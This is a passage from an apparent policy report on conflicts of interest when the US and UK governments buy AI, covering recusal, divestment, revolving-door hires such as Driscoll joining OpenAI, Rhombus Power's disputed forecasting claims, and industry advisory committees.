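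| Drafting a general plan for a department to adopt AI | Often not | The plan may be too broad to count as a particular matter |

A general plan can still strongly influence what a department buys. For example, the recruit might help write a plan requiring every office in a department to introduce an AI assistant by the end of the year, without naming a company. When the department buys assistants three months later, the recruit properly steps aside. By then nobody is asking whether ordinary software or more staff would have served some offices better, and the deadline favors companies with a finished product. The recruit has obeyed section 208, but an engineer with no tie to an AI company might have written a different plan.

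*The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, according to Kupor, OPM would not let a former private-sector employee make procurement decisions. This restriction covers the competition and the contract, but not the earlier decision that the agency needs AI. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there.

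Extending recusal to all AI work would solve this problem, but it would also limit how useful an AI expert could be. The Army has had this difficulty with part-time officers.

### Detachment 201

On June 13, 2025, the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as Army Reserve lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. According to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), they were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab and former chief research officer of OpenAI. The Army wanted senior advisers who would serve part-time "without leaving their careers".

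A spokesperson for the Army's chief of staff promised "firewalls" between the officers' Army work and their companies. Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, forms ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) reported that the officers would focus on broad subjects such as recruiting and training technical staff, not on large purchases.

Later that month reporters asked the Army what oversight it had. A spokesperson replied that the executives were not senior decision-makers and made no acquisition decisions, and that favoring one company would undermine the competition the Army wanted. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), published by Military.com, reported that the four would not step aside from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon, and found almost no systematic oversight of possible conflicts of interest.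 The timing added to the concern, because OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony and Meta had just agreed to pursue military work with Anduril.

The officers have far more money at stake in their companies than they earn from military service. Part-time service at Sankar's rank pays roughly $10,000 a year, which he pledged to give to an Army charity. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* puts Sankar's reported Palantir stock and options at more than $200 million. A 1 percent change in the share price would be worth about $2 million, or 200 times his annual military pay.

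On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political advocacy group, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate the appointments. According to MeriTalk, the group's letter cited the law on financial interests and warned that the officers might use their positions or nonpublic information to help their companies. The group did not identify a decision that any of the four officers had improperly influenced. The Next Web's account of the unit's expansion a year later mentions the request but no result.

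By 2026 the Army was describing its safeguards for Detachment 201 in much more detail. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Lt. Col. Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesperson, said recusal from any matter affecting members' financial interests "is mandatory". Members file a confidential financial disclosure, take annual ethics training and receive a legal review of each task. Howard also said the law bars them from choosing vendors.

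The Army's statements from 2025 and 2026 could both be true. Section 208 covers military officers, so the duty to step aside existed from the start, whatever the Army said in public. When asked about oversight, the Army described the officers' role in 2025 and a procedure in 2026. It may have created the procedure in between, or it may only have begun to explain one it already had.

The second cohort offers some evidence that the Army follows the procedure. On June 10, 2026, the Army commissioned Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of Cloudflare; Sam Pullara, chief technology officer of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reported shortly afterward that the Army had not given them projects because it was still reviewing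 their disclosures. They signed eight-year contracts that require at least 112 hours of service a year. The Navy was seeking technology professionals for its own reserve unit.

It is harder to judge whether the legal reviews keep the officers away from work that matters to their companies. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that Sankar could not deal with any AI program as a reservist but had helped with talent management. That strict limit keeps the Army from using much of what Sankar knows. Yet Howard told Business Insider that the unit's members concentrate on technology strategy, including AI, and were "directly advising our teams in making technical system changes" (Baker, 2026, *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*).

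The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first four executives with influencing data analysis for munitions supply chains, industrial investments, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but doesn't say who worked on what. The assignments matter because advice on autonomous systems might be harmless from someone whose company sells none, while an executive whose company hopes to supply them could shape what the Army later asks industry to build, even without seeing a bid.

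The officers' rank gives them influence beyond their assigned tasks. Lieutenant colonel is often the lowest rank that gets someone into a Pentagon meeting, and most officers need more than a decade to reach it. Executives who attend can build relationships with generals that last long afterward. Lawyers can approve a task, but they cannot easily control what senior officers later think of a company whose executive they know and like.

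### David Sacks's waivers and the 130-day limit

An official with a conflict of interest in a matter can recuse themselves from it or receive a waiver to work on it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency under White House waivers. He was a special government employee, a US official who is appointed to serve no more than 130 days in a year and may keep outside work.

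The 130-day cap only weakly limits influence. It lets a special government employee work half of a normal working year of about 260 days, and an adviser close to the president may need only a few meetings to settle a policy. Section 209 exempts special government employees, so a firm may keep paying them. Section 208 is therefore the main restraint on what they do, but it doesn't apply to anything covered by a waiver.

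It makes sense to allow waivers, because an adviser with a small stake in a fund that owns hundreds of companies could otherwise do almost nothing useful. Waivers are harder to justify when the adviser's holdings are in the industry they advise on. Anyone reading a waiver should therefore compare the financial interests it lets the official keep with the work it permits, and check whether the official has sold the largest holdings. A statement that the official has followed the ethics rules does not answer those questions, because the rules allow waivers.

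### Michael Obadal's Anduril shares

The Senate considered the case for divestment in 2025, when President Trump nominated Michael Obadal as under secretary of the Army, its second-highest civilian post. Obadal had retired from the Army and become a senior director at Anduril. He originally planned to resign from Anduril and forfeit any unvested stock units, but keep the vested ones and stay out of particular matters affecting the company, according to the agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics.

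The Intercept (2025) reported the plan on May 1, and senators questioned it a week later. According to Breaking Defense's *Army undersecretary nominee faces questions about financial ties to Anduril* (2025), the vested and unvested stock were each worth between $250,000 and $500,000. Anduril's shares did not trade on an exchange, so Obadal could not simply sell them.

Recusal would have been difficult in this job. The nominee could easily have stepped aside from Anduril's headset program, which the company had taken over from Microsoft in a deal worth up to $22 billion. But the under secretary also helps run the Army's general shift toward drones and new technology, and Senator Elissa Slotkin pointed out that Anduril was deeply involved in the same fields. In a letter to the nominee, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted that such work may fall outside the narrow legal definition of a "particular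 matter" and so require no recusal. She quoted the government's ethics office, which says divestiture is "strongly preferred" because it is a complete remedy.

*Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that Obadal gave way in August 2025, asking to revise the agreement and promising to hold no Anduril stock. The Senate confirmed the nominee 51 to 47 in September. An official can evidently divest from a private company by surrendering the shares, though this could cost up to half a million dollars for the vested shares alone. The senators had leverage because the nominee needed their votes, but no one has that leverage over a Tech Force manager or an officer in Detachment 201.

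Divestment removes an official's financial interest in a former employer but not friendships or loyalty. Obadal's agreement therefore also included a promise to stay out of contracts and other specific matters involving a former employer for two years, as a 2022 defense law requires. Warren had asked for four years, and for recusal from acquisition policy that would affect former employers.

Divestment does not stop an official from buying contractor stock later. Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of stock in SpaceX, a major Pentagon contractor, when the company went public in June 2026, according to NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor*. SpaceX had no Army contracts. An Army spokesperson said the holding was below the legal threshold for a conflict and that Obadal had had no professional or personal dealings with the company. The Project On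 Government Oversight objected to officials owning any stock in companies that do business with their agencies. The sum is unlikely to have changed a decision, but a simple ban on owning contractor stock would have spared the Army from having to defend the purchase.

Late divestment can raise doubts about whether an official favored a company. Emil Michael, who oversees AI at the Pentagon, made up to $24 million by selling a stake in xAI after the Pentagon had entered an agreement with the company, according to *US defense official overseeing AI reaped millions selling xAI stock*. The stake had been worth at most $1 million when Michael joined the department. The profit does not prove that he favored xAI, whose value may have risen for other reasons, but an earlier sale would have avoided the question.

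Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, made a similar complaint about Tech Force's own leadership, asking OPM's inspector general to investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor. In June 2026 Kupor reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of stock in Robinhood, a partner in the program he had promoted, according to CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*. The reports establish that Kupor had owned the stock. They do not show the facts that matter under section 208, which are whether he helped choose Robinhood as a partner and whether the partnership was likely to affect its share price.

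### The case for recruiting from industry

Government agencies badly need technical staff. Nextgov/FCW reports that the administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government in 2025. Kupor told Rogelberg that about half of federal employees are within ten years of retirement age. Only 7 percent are in entry-level jobs, compared with more than 20 percent of the wider US workforce. Almost anyone worth recruiting from a technology company has unvested stock, and Kupor considers making them forfeit it unworkable. In the example above, resigning would cost the recruit $266,667 on top of any cut in salary.

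Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides and found strong support for bringing technology experts into uniform, but nearly all of them criticized how the Army had handled it. One outside expert suggested also recruiting from delivery companies, since the military will need their logistics knowledge in a war. Miller told DefenseScoop that units respond differently to an adviser who wears the uniform and trains with them. Miller also credited the first four officers with helping the Army place software developers in operational units.

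Kupor does not deny the risk of conflicts, but argues that government too often lets a small risk rule out a large benefit. Critics question whether the government needs to take the risk. In comments to Nextgov/FCW, Cynthia Brown, CREW's senior ethics counsel, asked why the government was replacing technologists it already had with people who might still answer to an outside employer. Brown argued that if the government thinks it has found better people, they should leave their companies and join the government.

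Brown's objection is strongest where the government could have kept its own experts. It is weaker for skills the government never had, such as running a very large AI system, and even if the 2025 firings were mistakes, agencies still have vacancies to fill in 2026. But Tech Force's slow start had causes other than stock. It had hired roughly 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 were at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials blamed lengthy onboarding and hiring rules that favor veterans. By November about 500 engineers were working in agencies, half the goal for the first cohort.

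Most of the program is for people early in their careers, and OPM expects few of them to rely on the Justice Department's opinion. Agencies can get much of the benefit from recruits with no continuing tie to a supplier, and reserve the riskier terms for the few managers they can't otherwise attract. Where those managers work and what they are assigned to do matter more than a general promise to recuse themselves.

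Keeping good recruits would also reduce the need to borrow more. A House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent government jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The Institute for Law & AI proposed creating a similar route by executive order. Currently, the program's partner companies promise to consider its alumni for jobs, so even a recruit with no prior tie to a supplier may gain a reason to please one.

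### What an outsider can check

The public can find out more about senior officials than about other staff. Nominees for Senate-confirmed posts publish their financial disclosures and ethics agreements, and officials like Obadal and Kupor later report their stock trades. ProPublica's *Michael Obadal* is part of a searchable collection of thousands of such documents. The disclosures give figures in broad ranges and may be months old, but journalists and senators used them to find Obadal's Anduril stock before his confirmation vote. Anyone can also ask an agency for a copy of a waiver it has granted under section 208.

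Much less is public about borrowed staff. Members of Detachment 201 file confidential disclosures, and so do GS-14 employees whose duties require them to file. The public knows the names and employers of the seven officers and which companies partner with Tech Force, but generally can't see which company's employee works on which project, what the Army's lawyers decided about a particular task, or how many days a special government employee has worked.

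Recusal is hardest to confirm because it means not acting. An official may promise in an ethics agreement to stay out of a matter, but the absence of their name from meeting minutes is weak evidence that they did. An agency could make recusal easier to check by recording who took over each matter, and by giving that person's superiors no reason to consult the recused official. It could also publish each borrowed employee's company, assignment and list of excluded subjects without revealing the size of anyone's stock holdings. A rival bidder could then see that an engineer from OpenAI had helped write a department's AI plan, and ask who else had reviewed it.

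## Officials who leave for AI companies and former officials who sell for them

Recusal and divestment deal with ties that people bring into government, but officials can also form ties while in office, when they start thinking about their next job. An official who hopes to join a company can favor it without rigging an award, by accepting a late delivery without complaint, renewing a contract that deserved a second look, or giving way on data rights in a negotiation. Each choice is defensible by itself, and nobody at the company has to ask for it. The patent examiners described earlier showed this kind of leniency toward possible employers.

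Former officials can tell a company which office has money to spend and who has to approve a purchase, and their old colleagues return their calls. Their reputations also help sell the product. A retired general's praise suggests that someone competent has examined it, which matters to buyers who cannot easily judge an AI system themselves.

### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

The best-known American prosecution over a future job was that of Darleen Druyun, one of the Air Force's top procurement officials. In 2002 she was negotiating to lease 100 tanker planes from Boeing for more than $20 billion while also discussing a job there. Her daughter, who already worked at Boeing, helped start the job talks with the company's chief financial officer, Michael Sears. Druyun met Sears in October but did not step aside from Boeing matters until November. She joined the company in January 2003 on a salary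 of about $250,000.

Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004. At first she said the job talks had not affected her decisions. After failing a lie detector test, she admitted agreeing to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She also admitted favoring the company in earlier deals, and said that its hiring of her daughter and her daughter's fiancé had influenced her. She received nine months in prison and Sears received four. Congress stopped the lease, and in 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this and an unrelated case.

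Emails and dates made the job talks fairly easy to prove. The favors came out because Druyun confessed to them. An official who made the same concessions but waited until after leaving government to contact Boeing about a job would have left no such record, and prosecutors would have had much less evidence.

### What US law forbids

Four sets of rules apply to American officials who leave for a contractor.

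| Rule | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of job talks | Makes officials report the talks and step aside | Hopes that nobody has yet discussed |
| Pay ban in the Procurement Integrity Act | Bars pay from a contractor for one year after a key role in its contract, if the contract exceeds $10 million | Influence exercised in any other role |
| 18 U.S.C. 207 | Bars representing a company to the government for one year, two years or life | Advice given inside the company |
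| Extra Pentagon rules | Require an ethics opinion, and bar senior officials from lobbying the department for one or two years | Advice that does not support lobbying |

An official working on a purchase who is contacted by a bidder about a possible job must promptly report the contact in writing, then either turn the job down or step aside from the purchase. Officials senior enough to file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations with any employer. Rival bidders do not receive that notice, so they cannot check whether the official stepped aside in time.

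The pay ban covers only the contracting officer, the person who chose the winner, members of the evaluation board, heads of the technical and financial evaluation teams, program managers and their deputies, and people who personally made certain decisions worth more than $10 million. Someone who convinced the agency that it needed AI, or who drafted the requirement, may have held none of these roles. Officials it does cover can still work for a division or affiliate of the contractor that sells different products.

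Section 207 is a criminal law that restricts former officials' contact with the government. They may never represent a company on a contract or other specific matter in which they took part personally and substantially. For two years, they also may not represent a company on specific matters that were under their official responsibility during their last year in government, even if they did not work on those matters themselves. For one year, former senior officials may not contact their old department to seek official action on someone else's behalf. A new contract usually counts as a new matter, so the lifetime ban seldom covers a company's next sale.

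Former officials can comply with section 207 and still write a company's sales strategy. They may explain how a particular general makes decisions, edit the slides and coach the colleague who presents them, as long as the company does not attribute the advice to them when it deals with the agency. The law also exempts communications made solely to provide scientific or technological information, if the agency has approved procedures for receiving it. That exception is sensible, but a technical briefing on an AI model can easily turn into a sales pitch.

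The pay ban does not cover officials who leave to found a company, because it applies only when the company has already won a contract. *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation* (Edwards, 2026) describes a military AI startup founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. Such founders remain subject to section 207, but they can send a colleague to meet with the government in their place.

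### The Pentagon's extra rules, and its attempt to loosen them

Senior Pentagon officials who worked on large acquisitions must request a written ethics opinion before taking pay from a defense contractor within two years of leaving. The opinion lists the restrictions that apply to them but does not stop them from taking the job.

Section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization act bars officials equivalent in rank to three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years after they leave, and those equivalent to one- and two-star officers for one year. Unlike section 207, it also covers research, planning and other background work for lobbying.

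The Pentagon asked Congress to use the 2027 defense bill to loosen section 1045. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the proposal would end the one-year ban for the lower-ranking group and keep the two-year ban for the higher-ranking one. According to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*, the remaining ban would cover only the service or office where the official had worked, and the limit on behind-the-scenes work would end. The department argued that this limit is hard to enforce, and that the current rules hurt recruitment and may cut it off from its former staff's expertise. A similar attempt in 2020 failed.

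The Pentagon's position has some support from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works mainly for the department. IDA called section 1045 the most problematic of the provisions it reviewed, and considered its limit on behind-the-scenes work overly broad, ineffective against misuse of inside information, and only loosely related to improper influence. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, told Responsible Statecraft that former officials commonly get around cooling-off periods by "consulting" behind the scenes. The advocacy group Public Citizen suggested that the Pentagon's leaders were protecting their own job prospects.

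Both sides are partly right. The Pentagon cannot see who speaks at a company's internal strategy meetings, so it will rarely catch a violation. But removing the limit would legalize this kind of help, which companies value, because section 207 already permits it. Buyers could more easily require each bidder to list the former officials who worked on its bid, including those who never contacted the agency. Many contractors could not provide that list today, since GAO found that they undercount the former officials they employ, but a company can find out who worked on a single bid.

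### The Homeland Security official who joined CACI

A case involving ordinary computer support shows the limits of the pay ban most clearly. In September 2025, a subsidiary of the contractor CACI beat about 30 competitors to a five-year, $983 million agreement with the Department of Homeland Security to support the office of its chief information officer. Less than two months later, Chris Granger, that office's deputy head, joined CACI, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS*.

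CACI denied any link between the award and the job. It said it had checked Granger for conflicts before making an offer, reviewed the department's ethics memo and confirmed that he had no role in the purchase. It also said Granger works in a different line of business from the one that holds the agreement. Neither the department nor Granger responded to Wilkinson's questions.

Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former defense official, told Wilkinson that the chief information officer and deputy would probably take part in a decision about a contract for their whole office. McGinn was describing usual practice, not Granger's conduct, and none of the experts Wilkinson consulted called the move illegal. McGinn also considers the rules strong if people follow them.

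If CACI is right, the one-year pay ban never applied to Granger. If he had served on the evaluation board, the ban would normally have kept him off CACI's payroll until September 2026, unless his division at CACI sold something sufficiently different. The department's list of evaluators would show whether he served, as would the ethics memo if it describes his duties. Until one of them is released, the public has only CACI's account.

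Section 207 may restrict Granger even if he took no part in the award. If the purchase fell under his official responsibility as deputy, he cannot represent CACI to the government on that agreement for two years. He could still advise the colleagues who run the agreement, although CACI says his job is unrelated to it.

Wilkinson describes a similar move by Dave Larrimore, who had been the department's chief AI officer and chief technology officer. While Larrimore was there, the services company Amivero won much more of the department's business. The growth could have many causes, and the people and organizations involved deny wrongdoing. Moves like these are common. Jamison (2026), in *Former DHS Executive Mike Horton Named Blackwatch COO*, reports another by a former acting deputy chief information officer who had spent nearly 18 years at the department. An agency that treated every such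 departure as suspect would have little time for the ones that matter, where the person leaving chose the supplier, wrote the requirement or accepted the work.

### Dan Driscoll and OpenAI

Dan Driscoll had much more influence over what the government buys. He became Secretary of the Army in February 2025 and resigned on August 31, 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *Dan Driscoll Resigns as Army Secretary*. Two months later he joined OpenAI as senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national security, with a focus on US allies, and help its teams understand what national security institutions need.

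As Army secretary, Driscoll told an audience at an AI trade fair in June 2025, "Please, become rich off selling to the United States Army" (The New Republic, *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*). He also pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, according to *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'* (Rogelberg, 2026). OpenAI was one of many companies that stood to gain from this.

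OpenAI's defense business grew during the same period. In February 2026 the company agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). On the day Driscoll's resignation became public, the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT to its AI portal, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). But both decisions applied to the whole department, not just the Army, and the department added xAI's Grok to the portal at the same time. Neither article ties Driscoll to either decision.

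The test for capture is whether an Army secretary with no prospect of a technology job would have acted differently. Such a secretary would probably have done the same on commercial software, because President Trump ordered defense buyers in April 2025 to prefer commercial products. Driscoll may also have had a reason to leave that was unrelated to OpenAI. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he left after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The date he and OpenAI first discussed a job would be better evidence than his speeches.

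The pay ban would have kept Driscoll from joining OpenAI only if he had held one of the listed roles in a large contract with the company. Service secretaries rarely hold those roles, although James Roche was the deciding official for the F-35. Section 207 bars Driscoll from contacting his former department for OpenAI until September 2027, and section 1045 bars him from lobbying it until September 2028. Under the Pentagon's proposal, a future Army secretary in his position could lobby the rest of the department after a year.

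These bans mostly don't cover work with allied governments, because a foreign ministry is not a US agency. But for one year after they leave, section 207 bars former senior officials from advising a foreign government with the intent of influencing a US decision. During that year, Driscoll could help an ally plan its use of ChatGPT but could not help it ask the US government to pay for it.

Explaining to OpenAI's staff what national security institutions need is a part of the job that is harder to classify. If the explanation is preparation for a lobbying meeting at the Pentagon, section 1045 forbids it. If it helps engineers design a product the Pentagon will later want, it is probably legal and may be worth more to the company. It could also give the military a better product. Driscoll did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told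 Rogelberg that OpenAI hires significant government officials to strengthen its relationship and business with agencies. The company had already put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024.

### Hiring from both parties

AI companies hire from both Republican and Democratic administrations. OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, the architect of Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a policy team, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior Biden officials who went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, sees these hires as a hedge because the same people may hold power in a future Democratic administration.

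The tracker lists people the group found by searching for them, so it does not measure what share of former officials chose AI, or whether AI companies hire more of them than banks do. The group also defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms. It acknowledges that the Trump administration pushed out some senior civil servants, but replies that jobs exist outside AI. As a result, a change of government may bring a procurement office new officials who have recently worked for the same suppliers as the old ones.

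### Rhombus Power and its advisers

Former officials can help sell an AI product many years after their cooling-off periods end. The Palo Alto company Rhombus Power sells software that it says can predict military events. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (October 2026), an investigation by reporter Kyle Rempfer, is based on emails, military assessments, and interviews with former employees and government officials.

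Rhombus advertised its ties to about a dozen well-known national security figures. The most important was Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief until 2012. She advised Rhombus and helped run WestExec Advisors, a consultancy she had founded with Antony Blinken. WestExec helped Rhombus pitch directly to military commanders. In 2023 Flournoy wrote in Foreign Affairs that Rhombus was helping to warn US authorities of nuclear weapons movements that had often gone undetected. Retired generals made introductions and praised the product.

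Rhombus also gained exposure through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes American AI. Rhombus was the lead sponsor of SCSP's 2025 trade fair (SCSP, 2025), and its chief executive, Anshu Roy, gave a keynote there alongside Christopher Miller, a former acting defense secretary under Trump. When Rhombus sponsored the fair again in 2026, SCSP released a statement in which its president credited the company with "predictive foresight."

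Rhombus said its software had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. Its main selling point was its claim to have forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Roy said the system had done so "months in advance almost to the day", and told Ukraine's defense minister in a letter that the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. According to The New Republic, however, Rhombus predicted the timing with 80 percent certainty and was right to within a day. A dated copy of the forecast would show which account is correct, and how much the software added to the warnings American officials had been giving publicly for weeks before the invasion.

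Roy also claimed that about 25,000 of some 32,000 predictions in 2023, or 78 percent, were accurate. That figure means little unless the buyer knows how hard the predictions were. Suppose a country launches missiles on 20 days in a year. A program that predicts "no launch" every day will be right on 345 of 365 days, or about 95 percent, but will never warn of a launch. A buyer needs to know how many real events the system predicted, how many it missed and how many of its alarms were false.

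POGO reported, based on records and interviews, that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised. Military officials warned the company's staff, including Roy, several times to stop bypassing official contracting channels. Staff in at least one command believed that the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up the product's failures.

When a deal with Special Operations Command was in trouble, Roy emailed Flournoy, one of the company's advisers, "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM," and suggested that she talk to the commander. The email is good evidence of what Roy wanted, but it does not prove that she spoke to the commander or that doing so changed the budget. POGO says only that the campaign "appears to have helped" Rhombus stand out from its competitors.

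Whatever the cause, Rhombus did well. It worked on classified programs, won a multiyear foreign sale that American taxpayers financed, and signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may spend far less.

In the summer of 2026 a former Rhombus vice president, Douglas Woodall, sued the company, alleging that it had failed to report foreign contacts and had mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do. Rhombus sold those products overseas as relying on publicly available information. If the allegation about classified information is true, foreign customers were judging the software by results that it could not have produced from public data. A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate Woodall's allegations. His claims are unproven, but the law firm's investigation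 carries less weight than a court's finding would because Rhombus commissioned it.

None of the rules above would have prevented Flournoy from making a call. She had left the Pentagon more than a decade before her 2023 article, so every temporary ban had expired, and the lifetime ban covers only specific matters she handled in office. Lobbying law also leaves a gap. Registered lobbyists have to file regular reports, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Rhombus Power* names two for the company. But people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying do not have to register as that client's lobbyists, and a single phone call takes minutes. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026), Rempfer suggested that the title "strategic adviser" also alarms officials less.

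The staff who objected to Rhombus's methods were doing what an independent buyer should do, but someone might have overruled them. A commander who receives such a call can protect the staff by sending the contracting officer a note of it to file with the test results. If the commander then funds the product against the staff's advice, the file will at least contain the reasons.

### Britain after its appointments watchdog

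Britain relies on advice to regulate the jobs people take after leaving government, while the United States uses criminal law. Ministers and the most senior civil servants must seek advice before taking an outside job in the two years after they leave office. Until October 2025 they applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which could recommend conditions but could not punish anyone who ignored them. The government then abolished the committee and split its work between the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, who handles the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which handles those of senior officials.

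Former ministers who break the rules may now have to repay their severance, but this is a quarter of their annual ministerial salary, which is small compared with what an AI company can pay.

One of the old committee's last cases concerned Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, who became a paid adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft in October 2025. His government had hosted the first international AI safety summit and created an institute that tests AI companies' models, including Anthropic's. The committee let Sunak take the jobs on the condition that, for two years after leaving office, he not lobby the British government for the companies or advise them on bids for its contracts. He said he would give the pay to charity.

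Sunak's condition on bids covers the behind-the-scenes help that section 207 allows. But an American who breaks section 207 can go to prison, while Sunak risked little more than bad publicity if he broke his conditions. Neither government can easily observe advice given in private. Sunak's conditions on lobbying and bids ended in July 2026.

In Britain, departments themselves decide most applications from less senior civil servants to take outside jobs, and publish little about them. These officials often write the requirement for an AI tool and manage the contract afterward. A rival bidder may therefore know more about a former prime minister's new job than about the new job of the official who scored its bid.

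## Taking advice from industry boards, coalitions and funded institutes

Companies can also influence a purchase by advising the government. Advice matters most before the requirements are written, while officials are still deciding what the problem is, how urgent it is and what kind of product would solve it. Suppose a country's hospitals are slow to deliver test results. Officials will look at databases and AI if an advisory report blames scattered records, but at hiring if it blames a shortage of laboratory staff. If they decide to buy a database, even a fair competition months later will only pick the best database, though the hospitals may have needed more staff. A warning that other countries are pulling ahead can also make a year of trials seem too slow.

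Suppliers can gain from the advice of industry boards, coalitions and funded institutes even if it names no company. A company that receives a fifth of the government's AI spending can expect about $20 million of every extra $100 million the government spends. Rivals on the same advisory board therefore don't balance each other on whether to spend more.

### The US law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the main US law on outside advice. It applies to groups that Congress, the president or an agency establishes or uses to get advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that these committees must publish their papers without waiting for a request.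 The table lists the act's main safeguards, as well as financial disclosure, which comes from ethics law, and published dissent, which is optional.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced membership | A fair mix of viewpoints among the members | The act doesn't define balance, and some courts have declined to judge it |
| Open meetings and records | Advance notice, public access and published papers | Agencies may close meetings on classified matters, and working groups that report only to the committee can usually meet in private |
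| Disclosure of holdings | Members who serve as special government employees report their finances to ethics officials | The reports are usually confidential, and members who officially represent an industry don't file them |
| Published dissent | Members who disagree explain why in the final report | The act doesn't require it, so a report can hide a disagreement |

Written dissent takes the least effort of these safeguards and is probably the most useful to a buyer. A member who thinks ordinary software would do the job can say so in two pages, which gives an official who later writes the requirement an alternative to consider.

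Most of these rules do not apply to informal groups. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on judicial nominees, because the government had neither set it up nor controlled it. For the same reason, the act does not cover most think tanks and industry coalitions. Officials can also ask several companies for separate opinions, since the act covers only advice from a group. Britain has no general law of this kind. Its government publishes quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outsiders, but these include little about the advice given.

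### When advice and policy match

An idea can appear in an adviser's report and then in a later policy without the report having caused the policy, though critics often conclude that it did. The adviser and the government may have responded to the same facts, or to somebody else's earlier proposal. An institute in close touch with ministers may also know what they are about to announce, and publish the idea before they do.

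Counting only the recommendations a government adopts makes any adviser look influential. Suppose a supplier-funded institute makes 60 recommendations and the government adopts 12, or 20 percent. If the government also adopts 20 percent of the recommendations from comparable groups without supplier funding, the funding has made no visible difference. If it adopts only 5 percent of theirs, the funding may explain the gap, but so could better staff or closer political ties.

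Capture is less likely when people with nothing to sell support the advice, but they may support only part of it. Independent experts might agree that a government needs better health data, for example, without agreeing that one company should hold it. Comparing the advice with what disinterested people had already proposed shows what the adviser added, such as a bigger budget, a shorter deadline or a particular product.

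### Eric Schmidt and the commission on AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired two bodies that advised the US government on military technology: the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission's 15 members included senior people from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Others came from universities, research institutes, investment firms and earlier government careers.

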